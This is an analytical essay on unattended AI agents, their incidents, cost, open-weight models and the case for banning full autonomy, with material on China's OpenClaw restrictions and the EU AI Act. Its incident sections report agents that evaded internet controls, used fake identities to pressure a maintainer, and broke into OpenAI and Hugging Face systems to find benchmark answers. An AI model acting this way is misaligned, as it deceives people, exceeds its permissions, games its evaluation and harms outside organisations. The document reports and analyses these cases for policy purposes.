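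In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the exercise seem impossible by legitimate means. AISI can't yet say how far the agents treated the outside world as part of the exercise.

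These rates would be a poor estimate for other settings, and the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the other, much larger incident, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with weaker safeguards than it uses in its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face to look for answers to the exercises.

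METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the agents' behaviour. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports their findings that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They sent some 70,000 messages and files. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so most of what is known about the preceding weeks comes from OpenAI.

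Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that the intruder had altered its public models or datasets. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it was still checking whether the breach had affected customers' data.

Hugging Face later counted 17,600 actions (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Most of them failed, but together the agents still found a way in. The message board helped because one agent could continue where another had stopped, much as in the example where 30 tries replace a thousand runs.

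The agents' failures at their assigned work also contributed to the attack. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. The attack did not improve their scores. A benchmark table would have correctly shown that these agents could not do the hardest exercises, but it would not have shown that they could break into another company.

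OpenAI had several chances to end the series. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. After an outage in early July, security staff rebuilt the affected service, which wiped the board, but the agents had restored it by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it had improved its monitoring with hindsight from its investigation. In the terms of the table above, noticing a failure does little to prevent harm if the agents can continue afterwards.

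### What unreliability still prevents

Failure did limit the damage in several of these cases. The maintainer in AISI's tests saw through the agent's deception, and 112 of the 122 runs contained no unsanctioned action. The espionage group succeeded against only a handful of its 30 targets.

Errors also take up an attacker's time. If only one in 20 of an agent's claimed discoveries is real, and a person needs ten minutes to check each, finding a real one takes more than three hours of human work on average. That limits how many targets a small group can handle. Failed attempts also cost money. At the $51 that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged per task on the GDPx benchmark of professional work, 60 attempts would cost about $3,100. A spy agency could easily afford that, but it would make petty fraud unprofitable.

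Failures can give an attacker away, as the unusual traffic did at AISI, but many failures can also make the attack harder to follow. In a passage quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company explains that thousands of failed actions hid the successful path. Its staff needed AI tools to reconstruct what had happened.

The record is probably biased as well. People mostly learn of attacks that someone caught, so the known cases may make detection look more dependable than it is. Dramatic incidents also get far more attention than the many agents that fail quietly and harm nobody. Both biases are hard to measure, and the known cases are too few to estimate how often unattended agents cause harm.

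### Could a cheap scaffold have done the same?

Of the four cases, only the inbox deletion clearly involved an open-source agent that anyone could install.

| Case | Scaffold | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox deletion | OpenClaw, which is open source | Whichever model the user connects |
| Espionage campaign | Claude Code, in a custom framework with mostly open-source security tools | Claude, through Anthropic's service |
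| AISI runs | A government testing system | Mainly Mythos 5, with hacking filters off |
| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's internal testing system | Mainly an unreleased research model, with reduced safeguards |

The inbox deletion is therefore the best evidence that a cheap scaffold is enough for accidental harm, though the known damage was limited to one person's email. The espionage campaign supports a similar point about deliberate misuse, because Anthropic found that the attackers wrote code to connect existing tools rather than to create new ones. But the attackers were well resourced and skilled, and they had access to a leading commercial model. Anthropic could also ban their accounts once it detected them.

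The two incidents from July 2026 are better evidence about advanced models than about scaffolds. A hobbyist with mini-SWE-agent could not have used OpenAI's research model, and would normally have faced the developer's filters when using Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI forecasts that other models, including open-source ones, will soon reach comparable capabilities, which would remove much of this limit.

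A minimal scaffold could make unsanctioned behaviour more likely. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production scaffold and system prompt. OpenAI doesn't separate the scaffold's effect from the prompt's, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its public products are safer than its test systems. Still, a large effect would make sense, because a short loop that only passes commands to a shell lacks the instructions and checks that a company adds before it sells an agent.

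## Which parts of an unattended agent are scarce?

A hobbyist who wanted to repeat the attack on Hugging Face could copy an agent loop in an afternoon, but could not get OpenAI's unreleased model. For the purposes of a ban, an input is scarce if few people can supply it and a user who loses it can't soon replace it. The table applies this test to each input an unattended agent needs. The replacement times are rough judgements, not measurements.

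| Input | Who can supply it | Time to replace it | What withdrawing it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop code | Any programmer, or a coding agent | Minutes | Almost nothing |
| Tools | Free software, and companies that open their services to programs | Minutes for a shell or browser, perhaps never for one company's service | Work that needs that tool |
| Permission to act | Whoever controls the machine or account | Seconds on the user's own machine | Unattended runs on computers that an employer manages |
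| A machine for the scaffold | Anyone with a laptop or a rented server | Minutes to a day | The current run |
| A hosted model | Its developer and a few cloud partners | Minutes for a slightly weaker model, months for an equal if it was the best | Every agent that uses the model |
| An open-weight model | Anyone with a copy and enough hardware | Minutes to switch to another host | Nothing for people who hold a copy |
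| Money for model calls | The user, an employer or a thief | Depends on the user | All paid calls, once the credit runs out |
| Accounts and credentials | The bank, employer or website that issues them | Minutes for an email address, perhaps never for one company's systems | Whatever needs that account |

### Code, money and passwords

Withdrawing loop code would stop few agents. Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven agents they studied runs on a general-purpose framework such as LangChain, so no framework vendor could disable them. Users can also switch scaffolds easily. Codex can import sessions and settings from Claude Code, and OpenHands reads Claude Code's plugin format. Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's source, but a snapshot circulated, and Barbaste and colleagues used it for their study.

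When the model runs elsewhere, the scaffold needs so little computing power that an old laptop can run it. The model calls cost more, though prices vary widely by model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of hacking exercises that use 100 million tokens each. At advertised prices, a run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Lack of money would therefore keep hardly anyone from running one agent on a cheap model, though it would limit someone trying to run thousands on the best models.

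Of an agent's inputs, credentials vary the most in how hard they are to get. An agent can open a new email account in minutes, but only a bank can give it access to a particular person's savings. Summer Yue's agent could delete her email only because she had connected it to her inbox. Whoever issues a credential can usually cancel it at once, which blocks the agent from that service without affecting other agents. This doesn't limit the harm if the agent finds another credential, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

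### How training replaced the 2023 prompts

The model is harder to replace than the scaffold, partly because it now does work that scaffolds once tried to do. In 2023, AutoGPT and BabyAGI relied on instructions in GPT-4's prompt for choosing a command or managing a task list. GPT-4 could follow them for a few steps, but a prompt could not give it much practice at recovering from a failed command.

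Developers have since trained models on the tasks that agents perform. In the simpler method, they collect records of agents that finished a task, including every command and its output. They then adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make it more likely to produce the same commands in the same situations.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and a program scores them. Suppose it tries eight times to repair a failing test, and two attempts pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25. A common method compares each attempt with that average:

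- Each passing attempt: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75
- Each failing attempt: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

Training then makes the outputs in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. Over many tasks, the model acquires habits that often lead to a pass, such as reading the whole error message or rerunning the test after an edit, so the scaffold no longer has to prompt for them. This helps explain why mini-SWE-agent works without most of the special tools its predecessor needed.

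Training for long tasks is hard. If all eight attempts fail, the same arithmetic makes every number zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. An attempt that lasts hours costs far more to run than a short one, and a single score at the end does little to identify which of several hundred commands caused the failure. The method also needs a reliable way to score the result, which is easier to devise for a program than for a market report.

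The training method isn't secret. Several groups have published models that they trained on records of bug repairs, mostly starting from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. But Shibaev and colleagues found that training a model on one coding task didn't generally improve its performance on others, even when the tasks used the same code. They trained Qwen models separately to write a function, complete a half-written one or repair a broken file in Django. They tested the models without a scaffold, so the experiment didn't measure any improvement in using tools. Still, the result suggests that a generally capable agent needs training on a wide range of tasks, and few organisations can afford to build and run enough of them.

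The leading companies reveal little about how they train their models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement since 2023 came from training on agent tasks and how much from larger models and better data.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Most people use the best models through a company's servers, and the company can cut off their access. The US government tested this in June 2026, though it was not targeting unattended agents.

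On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring US permission before any foreign national could use either model, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

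According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and applied to foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and have it find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that this was routine defensive work. When Anthropic repeated the test, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that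 finding, and the government's letter gave no technical details to compare it with.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often. Ghaffary and Eastland report that Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. They add that the order raised legal questions about whether export controls can regulate access to a model.

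The withdrawal of Fable 5 was fast and thorough. A single company controlled access to the model, so nobody had to find the agents that used it or examine their scaffolds. But Anthropic's other models stayed online, so a developer whose nightly job used Fable 5 could switch it to Opus 4.8 by changing the model's name in her settings. She would have lost whatever advantage Fable 5 had over the next-best model, but she would still have had an unattended agent.

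The episode is a mild test, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days and few people could have come to depend on it. An order covering every model from every US company would have done much more damage, and users would have turned to open-weight models. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) mentions the complaint that even the short suspension gave Chinese open-source developers valuable time.

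### How far behind are open-weight models?

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. AISI points out that the developer also permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban users or add safeguards to every copy. Users can often remove the safeguards already in the weights. A government could pressure companies to stop hosting the model. That would inconvenience new users but would not affect anyone running a private copy.

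How much a government gains by withdrawing hosted models therefore depends on how far open models lag behind them. Epoch AI compared the two groups on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, up from three in its earlier study, which covered 2023 to October 2025.

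That rule is generous to open models, since it allows for the uncertainty in their scores. If the open model's estimated score must strictly exceed the closed one's, the lag grows to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI also warns that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and companies don't always release their best models.

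AISI found a similar lag in hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about as well as one from five months earlier. In AISI's internal tests through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

Open-weight models can be only a few months behind the leading models and still be much less capable if the leaders have just improved quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) lists GLM-5.2 at 51 on a general index, level with GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Fable 5 already scores 60. The Decoder reports that a later open-weight model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American government test of hacking but still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI has recorded.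 If the lag of four to seven months holds, an open-weight model should match them between August and November 2026, though AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether that will happen.

### Can open-weight models do long jobs alone?

Most of these comparisons don't measure long unattended work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast, but paying customers often supervise those tasks. In *Two Chinese AI Giants Clash on the Coding Frontier*, Skeptik Log (2026) is impressed that GLM-5.1 can work on one task for eight hours. AutoGPT could also run all night, so the length of a run doesn't show that the result was good.

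AISI's simulated corporate network, called The Last Ones, comes closer. An agent has to complete a chain of 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even when it came out.

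On this evidence, the lag is longer for extended work than for short tasks, especially for DeepSeek V4 Pro. That would be a problem for anyone who picks a cheap model because it does well on short bug repairs. AISI considers this result weaker evidence than its short-task results because the test used fewer networks, and AISI can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The simulated network also had no active defenders. Repeating the comparison on long programming jobs, with the same scaffold and budget, would show whether the lag is specific to hacking.

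### What it takes to run one

An open-weight model is free to download, but the computer running it has to hold all of its parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At 8 bits each, a billion parameters take up one gigabyte. Rounding them to 4 bits halves that, usually with some loss of accuracy. Kimchi, a vendor's blog, gives the sizes of the two DeepSeek models below. The figure for GLM-5.2 comes from just-a-tourist's *The Vanishing Moat*, and the one for Kimi K3 comes from the investor Tunguz.

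| Model | Parameters | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 284 GB | 142 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 753 GB | 377 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 1,600 GB | 800 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

The context also needs memory. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 GB, so it could hold DeepSeek V4 Pro at 4 bits, while Kimi K3 would need two such servers. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses only 49 billion parameters for each token, so it is fast for its size, but this doesn't reduce the memory it needs. V4 Flash at 4 bits would fit on an expensive desktop computer with 192 GB of suitable memory.

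Few users need to buy any of this. At an illustrative $25 an hour, renting an eight-chip server for a year costs $219,000, and one hour costs as much as 250 bug repairs with DeepSeek V4 Pro through a hosting company. Because anyone may host an open-weight model, a user banned by one company can try another. AISI used hosts other than the models' developers. A private server makes sense mainly for an organisation with a heavy workload or a strong reason to avoid hosting companies, such as a company with secret data or a criminal group.

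### For whom is reliability scarce?

Reliability is no longer scarce for short code repairs with good tests. Several competing companies sell models that can reliably make these repairs for a few cents, and open-weight models will still work if all of those companies withdraw theirs.

A capable model is scarcer for work that only the newest closed models do well. The provider's approved customers can use these models immediately, and everyone else has to wait for open-weight models to catch up. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months on long tasks too, METR's doubling times imply that the best closed models can handle tasks roughly 1.5 to 5 times as long as open-weight models can. A government that withdraws a hosted model therefore delays access to its capabilities by months rather than years, unless the lag grows. It could grow if companies keep their best models private for longer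 or if developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek stop publishing their weights.

For long jobs that no program can check, reliability is scarce for everyone, including the companies that make the models. OpenAI's agents failed to complete most four-to-eight-hour research tasks alone, and its researchers couldn't have got an agent that did by spending more or using a better account. Nobody can say how long this will last, because nobody has measured 99% reliability on such work for any model, open or closed.

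## Can full autonomy be banned if the loop is cheap?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Hugging Face researchers Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and Pistilli make the best-known case against fully autonomous agents. They argue that the more control a user gives up to an agent, the greater the risk to people, and conclude that nobody should build agents to which people give up all control.

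### A line drawn at writing new code

The five levels of their scale differ in how much the model controls what the program does. The last column shows how each level applies to the failing test.

| Level | What the model decides | The failing test |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | A script prints the model's explanation of the error |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | The model labels the error "code" or "network", and the script runs the matching routine |
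| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | The model chooses "rerun test" and names the test |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and whether to continue | The model searches, edits and retests with the tools it has |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | The model writes its own script to reproduce the bug, and runs it |

At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. A fully autonomous agent can write and run new code beyond the limits set in advance, and could open a security hole that its developers did not foresee.

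By this definition, almost any coding agent with a shell could qualify for the top level. A sandbox might count as a constraint set in advance, but the scale doesn't specify how tight it must be. The scale also ranks agents differently from the five user roles of Feng and colleagues. A coding agent that asks before every command can still write new code, so it could reach the top of the Hugging Face scale while its user remains an approver. An inbox agent that can only read, archive and delete email is a multi-step agent, even if it runs all night unwatched. A law meant to prevent accidents like Summer Yue's would need a definition that covers the inbox agent.

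The researchers argue that risk rises with autonomy by discussing how 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency, fare at higher levels of autonomy. They draw on earlier research and product descriptions, and don't measure the risk. On safety, they argue that individually harmless steps can combine into something harmful. An agent that operates a computer the way a person does can also delete files or spend money without setting off any warning.

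This is a good argument for caution at every level, but a weaker one for a ban that starts at the fifth. An agent with fixed tools can also combine harmless steps, and one with access to a bank account can empty it without writing any code. The researchers say they find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, but their appendix lists the complete automation of complex processes as a benefit. They may mean that the benefit doesn't justify the risk, but that is a different claim, and whether it's true depends on the job.

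"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared several warning systems and discovered the error. The example supports keeping a person in charge of irreversible decisions, but it is less relevant to a code repair that a developer can discard.

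### What the researchers ask for

The Hugging Face researchers accept semi-autonomous agents, but they want developers to adopt clear levels of autonomy, build reliable ways for people to override agents, and find ways to verify that agents stay within their limits. They don't propose a regulator, a penalty or a way to detect violations, so their claim is mainly about what developers ought to do. The objection that a legal ban would be unenforceable therefore applies to a stronger position than theirs.

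Cihon argues in *Chilling autonomy* that existing laws on AI, liability, consumer protection and cybercrime can push developers towards agents that people can oversee.

Their employer also publishes smolagents, an open-source library for building agents, and they adapted their scale from the library's announcement. Some of the agents it supports act by writing and running code. The limit they propose is therefore close to what ordinary developer tools already do, though this doesn't refute their argument.

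### Does "cheap to do" mean "pointless to forbid"?

The enforceability objection runs as follows:

1. The agent loop is short, and anyone can copy it.
2. Letting an agent act without approval can be a matter of changing one setting.
3. A ban on building fully autonomous agents would therefore restrict nothing scarce.
4. A ban that restricts nothing scarce is pointless.

The loop is public and short, at about 90 lines for a working version. There is also good evidence that autonomy can be a setting. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) examined AutoGen, an open-source framework in which each agent has a parameter called `human_input_mode`. The agent asks for human input after every step if the parameter is set to "always", and doesn't ask at all if it is set to "never".

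Three of the researchers then read the code of ten applications built with AutoGen and graded each without running it. They gave seven the highest autonomy rating for human involvement. They gave eight the highest rating for actions because they could execute arbitrary code. Ten applications are too few to represent the field, and some are platforms on which users can build agents with more or less supervision. But the study shows that developers often choose the unattended setting.

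Whether a ban would restrict anything scarce depends on what "fully autonomous" means. If it means acting without approval, a ban would restrict nothing scarce. If it means being able to finish long jobs alone, a ban would restrict capable models, which few companies can make. The US order of June 2026 took one such model offline within hours, although open-weight models tend to catch up within months.

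The last step of the objection is the weakest. Laws forbid many things that cost almost nothing to do, such as speeding, dumping rubbish in a river and sending spam. A rule deters someone who weighs only money if the chance of detection multiplied by the fine exceeds the gain from breaking it. A company that saves $10,000 a year with unattended agents and faces a 5% chance of detection would stop if the fine were above $200,000. A hobbyist with the same gain and a 0.1% chance of detection would stop only if the fine were above $10 million, which a court could never collect. The cost of writing the loop doesn't enter the calculation. A cheap loop makes enforcement harder mainly because more people can run one, many of them in places no inspector will check.

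The value of a partly obeyed ban depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose 1,000 people run unattended agents, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a serious accident. They will cause ten accidents on average. If 900 of them obey a ban, the average falls to one, though the chance of at least one accident is still 63% (1 − 0.99^100). If the danger comes instead from a few people who intend harm, and they ignore the ban, it may prevent nothing.

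### Four things a ban could forbid

"Building a fully autonomous agent" could mean several acts, which differ in how visible they are and how much legitimate work depends on them.

| What the law forbids | What an inspector could see | Lawful use it would catch | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing scaffolds | Public code and downloads | Research, teaching and supervised coding agents | Existing copies and short private scripts |
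| Offering modes that skip approval | Product settings and documentation | Tests in containers and overnight repairs | Scaffolds that users alter, and people who approve everything |
| Running agents unattended | Workplace computers and some providers' logs | Scheduled maintenance and responses to alerts at night | Private use, especially with open-weight models |
| Training models able to work alone | Large training projects and test results | The same models working under supervision | Models that people have already downloaded |

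If a ban covered publishing scaffolds, inspectors could easily find public code, and the AutoGen study suggests they could grade some of it. The study's three raters agreed fairly well about human involvement (0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but much less about what actions an application could take (0.30), partly because developers can add their own tools. A user can also turn a supervised scaffold into an unattended one by deleting its approval gate, so an effective ban would have to cover supervised scaffolds too. Even then, anyone who could write a 90-line loop could build their own unattended scaffold.

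A ban on offering modes that skip approval would be easier to police, because a few companies make the most popular products and document their settings. But the presence of an approval step is a poor test, because even in AutoGen's "always" mode, an agent can continue after a delay if its developer has set an automatic reply. A milder law could allow modes that skip approval but regulate the default, or it could require a sandbox whenever a user turns approvals off. The sandbox requirement would still allow most of the overnight coding jobs that a ban would stop.

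In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) proposes regulating agents by how autonomously they operate, measured by their sequences of actions. A model provider could apply this idea by counting how many actions an agent takes between messages from its user. A run of 500 actions would suggest that the agent was unattended, but the user might have been watching without typing. A script could also make an unattended agent look supervised by sending "continue" after every tenth action. If someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, there is no provider to count its actions.

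Only a ban on training models able to work alone would directly target the scarce input. It would also sacrifice the most usefulness, because the ability to recover from errors that lets a model run overnight also helps a developer working with it during the day. Setting a threshold would also be hard. Many existing rules use the amount of computation as a proxy for danger, but Osogami points out that agents can gain capabilities from computation when they run, which a limit on training would miss.

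### China's restrictions on OpenClaw

China had to deal with unattended agents in March 2026, when OpenClaw became very popular there. The Straits Times' *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* reports that government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing it on office devices. Its sources are unnamed people who knew about the notices.

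Some notices only required approval before use, while others banned certain employees from installing OpenClaw on office computers and on personal phones that used the company's network. One person said the ban also covered the families of military personnel. Several institutions told staff to report existing installations so that security teams could check and possibly remove them, which suggests the institutions didn't know who had it.

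The industry ministry's vulnerability database published guidelines for everyone else. According to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, users should run the latest official version, limit its exposure to the internet and grant as few permissions as possible. They should not install it with an administrator account, switch off the logs or add skills that require passwords. These rules cover configuration, and someone who follows all of them can still leave the agent running overnight.

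Meanwhile, local governments were offering money to people who built on OpenClaw. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, asked for comments on a draft policy with subsidies of up to 2 million yuan ($289,000), and agencies in other cities, including Wuxi, announced similar support. Tencent, Alibaba and other companies released their own versions of OpenClaw. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw AI agent craze sweeps China as authorities seek to clamp down* (2026) reports that adoption surged even as the authorities barred state-run enterprises from using it.

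On 31 March, China's national cybersecurity standards body issued a more detailed draft guide to "OpenClaw class" agents. It covers how to install, configure, use and remove them, and how organisations should oversee them, according to MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026). The consultation closed on 15 April. Two days later, the national emergency response team published its own advice on using OpenClaw safely (Digital Policy Alert, *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team issued advisory on secure deployment*, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine* mentions bans in several schools and self-described "lobster victims" whose agents had deleted documents or disobeyed orders.

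On 8 May, three Chinese national authorities issued opinions on agents in general. The State Council's announcement defines agents as systems capable of autonomous perception, decision-making and execution, so autonomy is part of what the government set out to promote. The opinions distinguish between decisions that only users may make, those that agents may make with a user's authorisation, and those that agents may make autonomously, according to Hogan Lovells' *The Month in 5 Bytes* (2026).

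City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that high-risk sectors such as healthcare will face mandatory standards, filing requirements and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. Users are to keep the final say. The headline may overstate how binding the document is, since Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls it "high-level opinions" that prepare for later rules. Caixin's analysis in China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* explains that the opinions also support a national target of more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and agents by 2027.

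China therefore never tested a general ban on unattended agents. It restricted one program in state-run workplaces, and its stated concern was security more than autonomy. The episode shows that a government can consider the same free software unacceptable in a bank and worth subsidising in a start-up. An institution can enforce such a rule because it controls the computers, the network and the employee's job. But these accounts don't give the number of installations that security teams found or removed, so they don't show how well the notices worked. They also don't show that China's government, despite its unusual power over companies and the internet, could keep people from running such an agent at home.

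### What Article 14 requires, and from when

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, not for agents in general. High-risk systems include AI used for hiring, credit scoring and border control, and AI in certain products that fall under EU safety law. The requirement would cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but normally not one that repairs a company's failing tests.

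Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to interpret a system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to competent people. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so an agent could take many steps between human decisions and still comply.

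The duty doesn't apply yet. The main high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

How the duty will apply to agents is open to argument. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, argues that oversight must work for each tool call, because a series of harmless-looking actions can cause a loss even if the model passed every check before release. This is one contributor's reading, and the Commission hasn't adopted it by hosting the post. If regulators adopted it, companies would need detailed records of their agents' actions, but might not need a person to approve each one.

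### An approval gate that nobody uses well

A law could require human approval and still leave no one in control. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. People who approve one prompt after another stop paying attention. Over a longer period, they do less of the work themselves and become worse at recognising when the agent has gone wrong. Two of the three also wrote the earlier Hugging Face paper, so they make this argument as supporters of human control.

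They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on user approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. The agent would then get better at winning approval without getting better at the work. They present this as a risk. Much of their evidence about declining skills comes from other kinds of automation, self-reports and early studies of chatbots. The experiment that Anthropic commissioned, in which most testers approved a dangerous command, supports the claim about attention more directly.

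Mitchell and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. A regulator could then require a minimum catch rate instead of just an approval button. The catch rate would measure control better, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without overseeing any better.

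They also recommend specifying in advance which actions an agent may take without approval, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need it. On this view, unattended operation can be part of good oversight. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) similarly describes control as design decisions before a system runs, operational decisions while it runs, and review afterwards. A developer who writes a deny rule before an overnight run and reads the patch the next morning gives up only control during the run.

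### Who would change their behaviour?

A ban doesn't have to stop every hobbyist to have an effect, because most people use products from a few companies and many leave the settings alone. Most interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks in place, although anyone could bypass them. A legally required default would probably influence people who leave the checks on more than those who deliberately turn them off.

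Large companies also have reputations to protect and money to lose. The 2025 Hugging Face paper notes that technology companies had refrained from releasing agents that make purchases on their own, over concerns that the agents could drain bank accounts. The companies held back without a ban on autonomy, but competition may end that restraint. Feng and colleagues cite the paper's call to stop and observe that the development of autonomous agents has continued.

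Liability would put pressure on the same companies without requiring a legal definition of full autonomy. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, argues that a developer shouldn't escape responsibility for an injury merely because the exact way an agent caused it was new or hard to trace. A company could then run agents unattended where accidents would cost it little and keep people involved elsewhere. But compensation is little help if the harm is irreversible, or if the person responsible has no money or can't be found.

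Opponents of a ban can point to the work it would stop. Palmer, in *The red flag for AI?*, compares human approval of every decision to a person walking in front of a vehicle. He prefers testing before release, live monitoring and automatic circuit breakers that halt a misbehaving system, and he warns that places with stricter rules will lose the benefits to others. His case is strong for jobs like the overnight code repair, where the developer would lose a service that costs a few cents and gain little safety. It is weaker where damage is fast and permanent, because a circuit breaker helps only if it trips in time. One team at OpenAI had seen agents reaching the internet weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and nobody stopped them.

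Opponents are also right that a ban would hardly affect a determined attacker. Breaking into computers is already a crime in most countries, whether a person or an agent types the commands, and someone willing to commit that crime is unlikely to be deterred by another law about approval settings. Most of a ban's benefit would have to come from preventing accidents among people and companies that usually obey the law.
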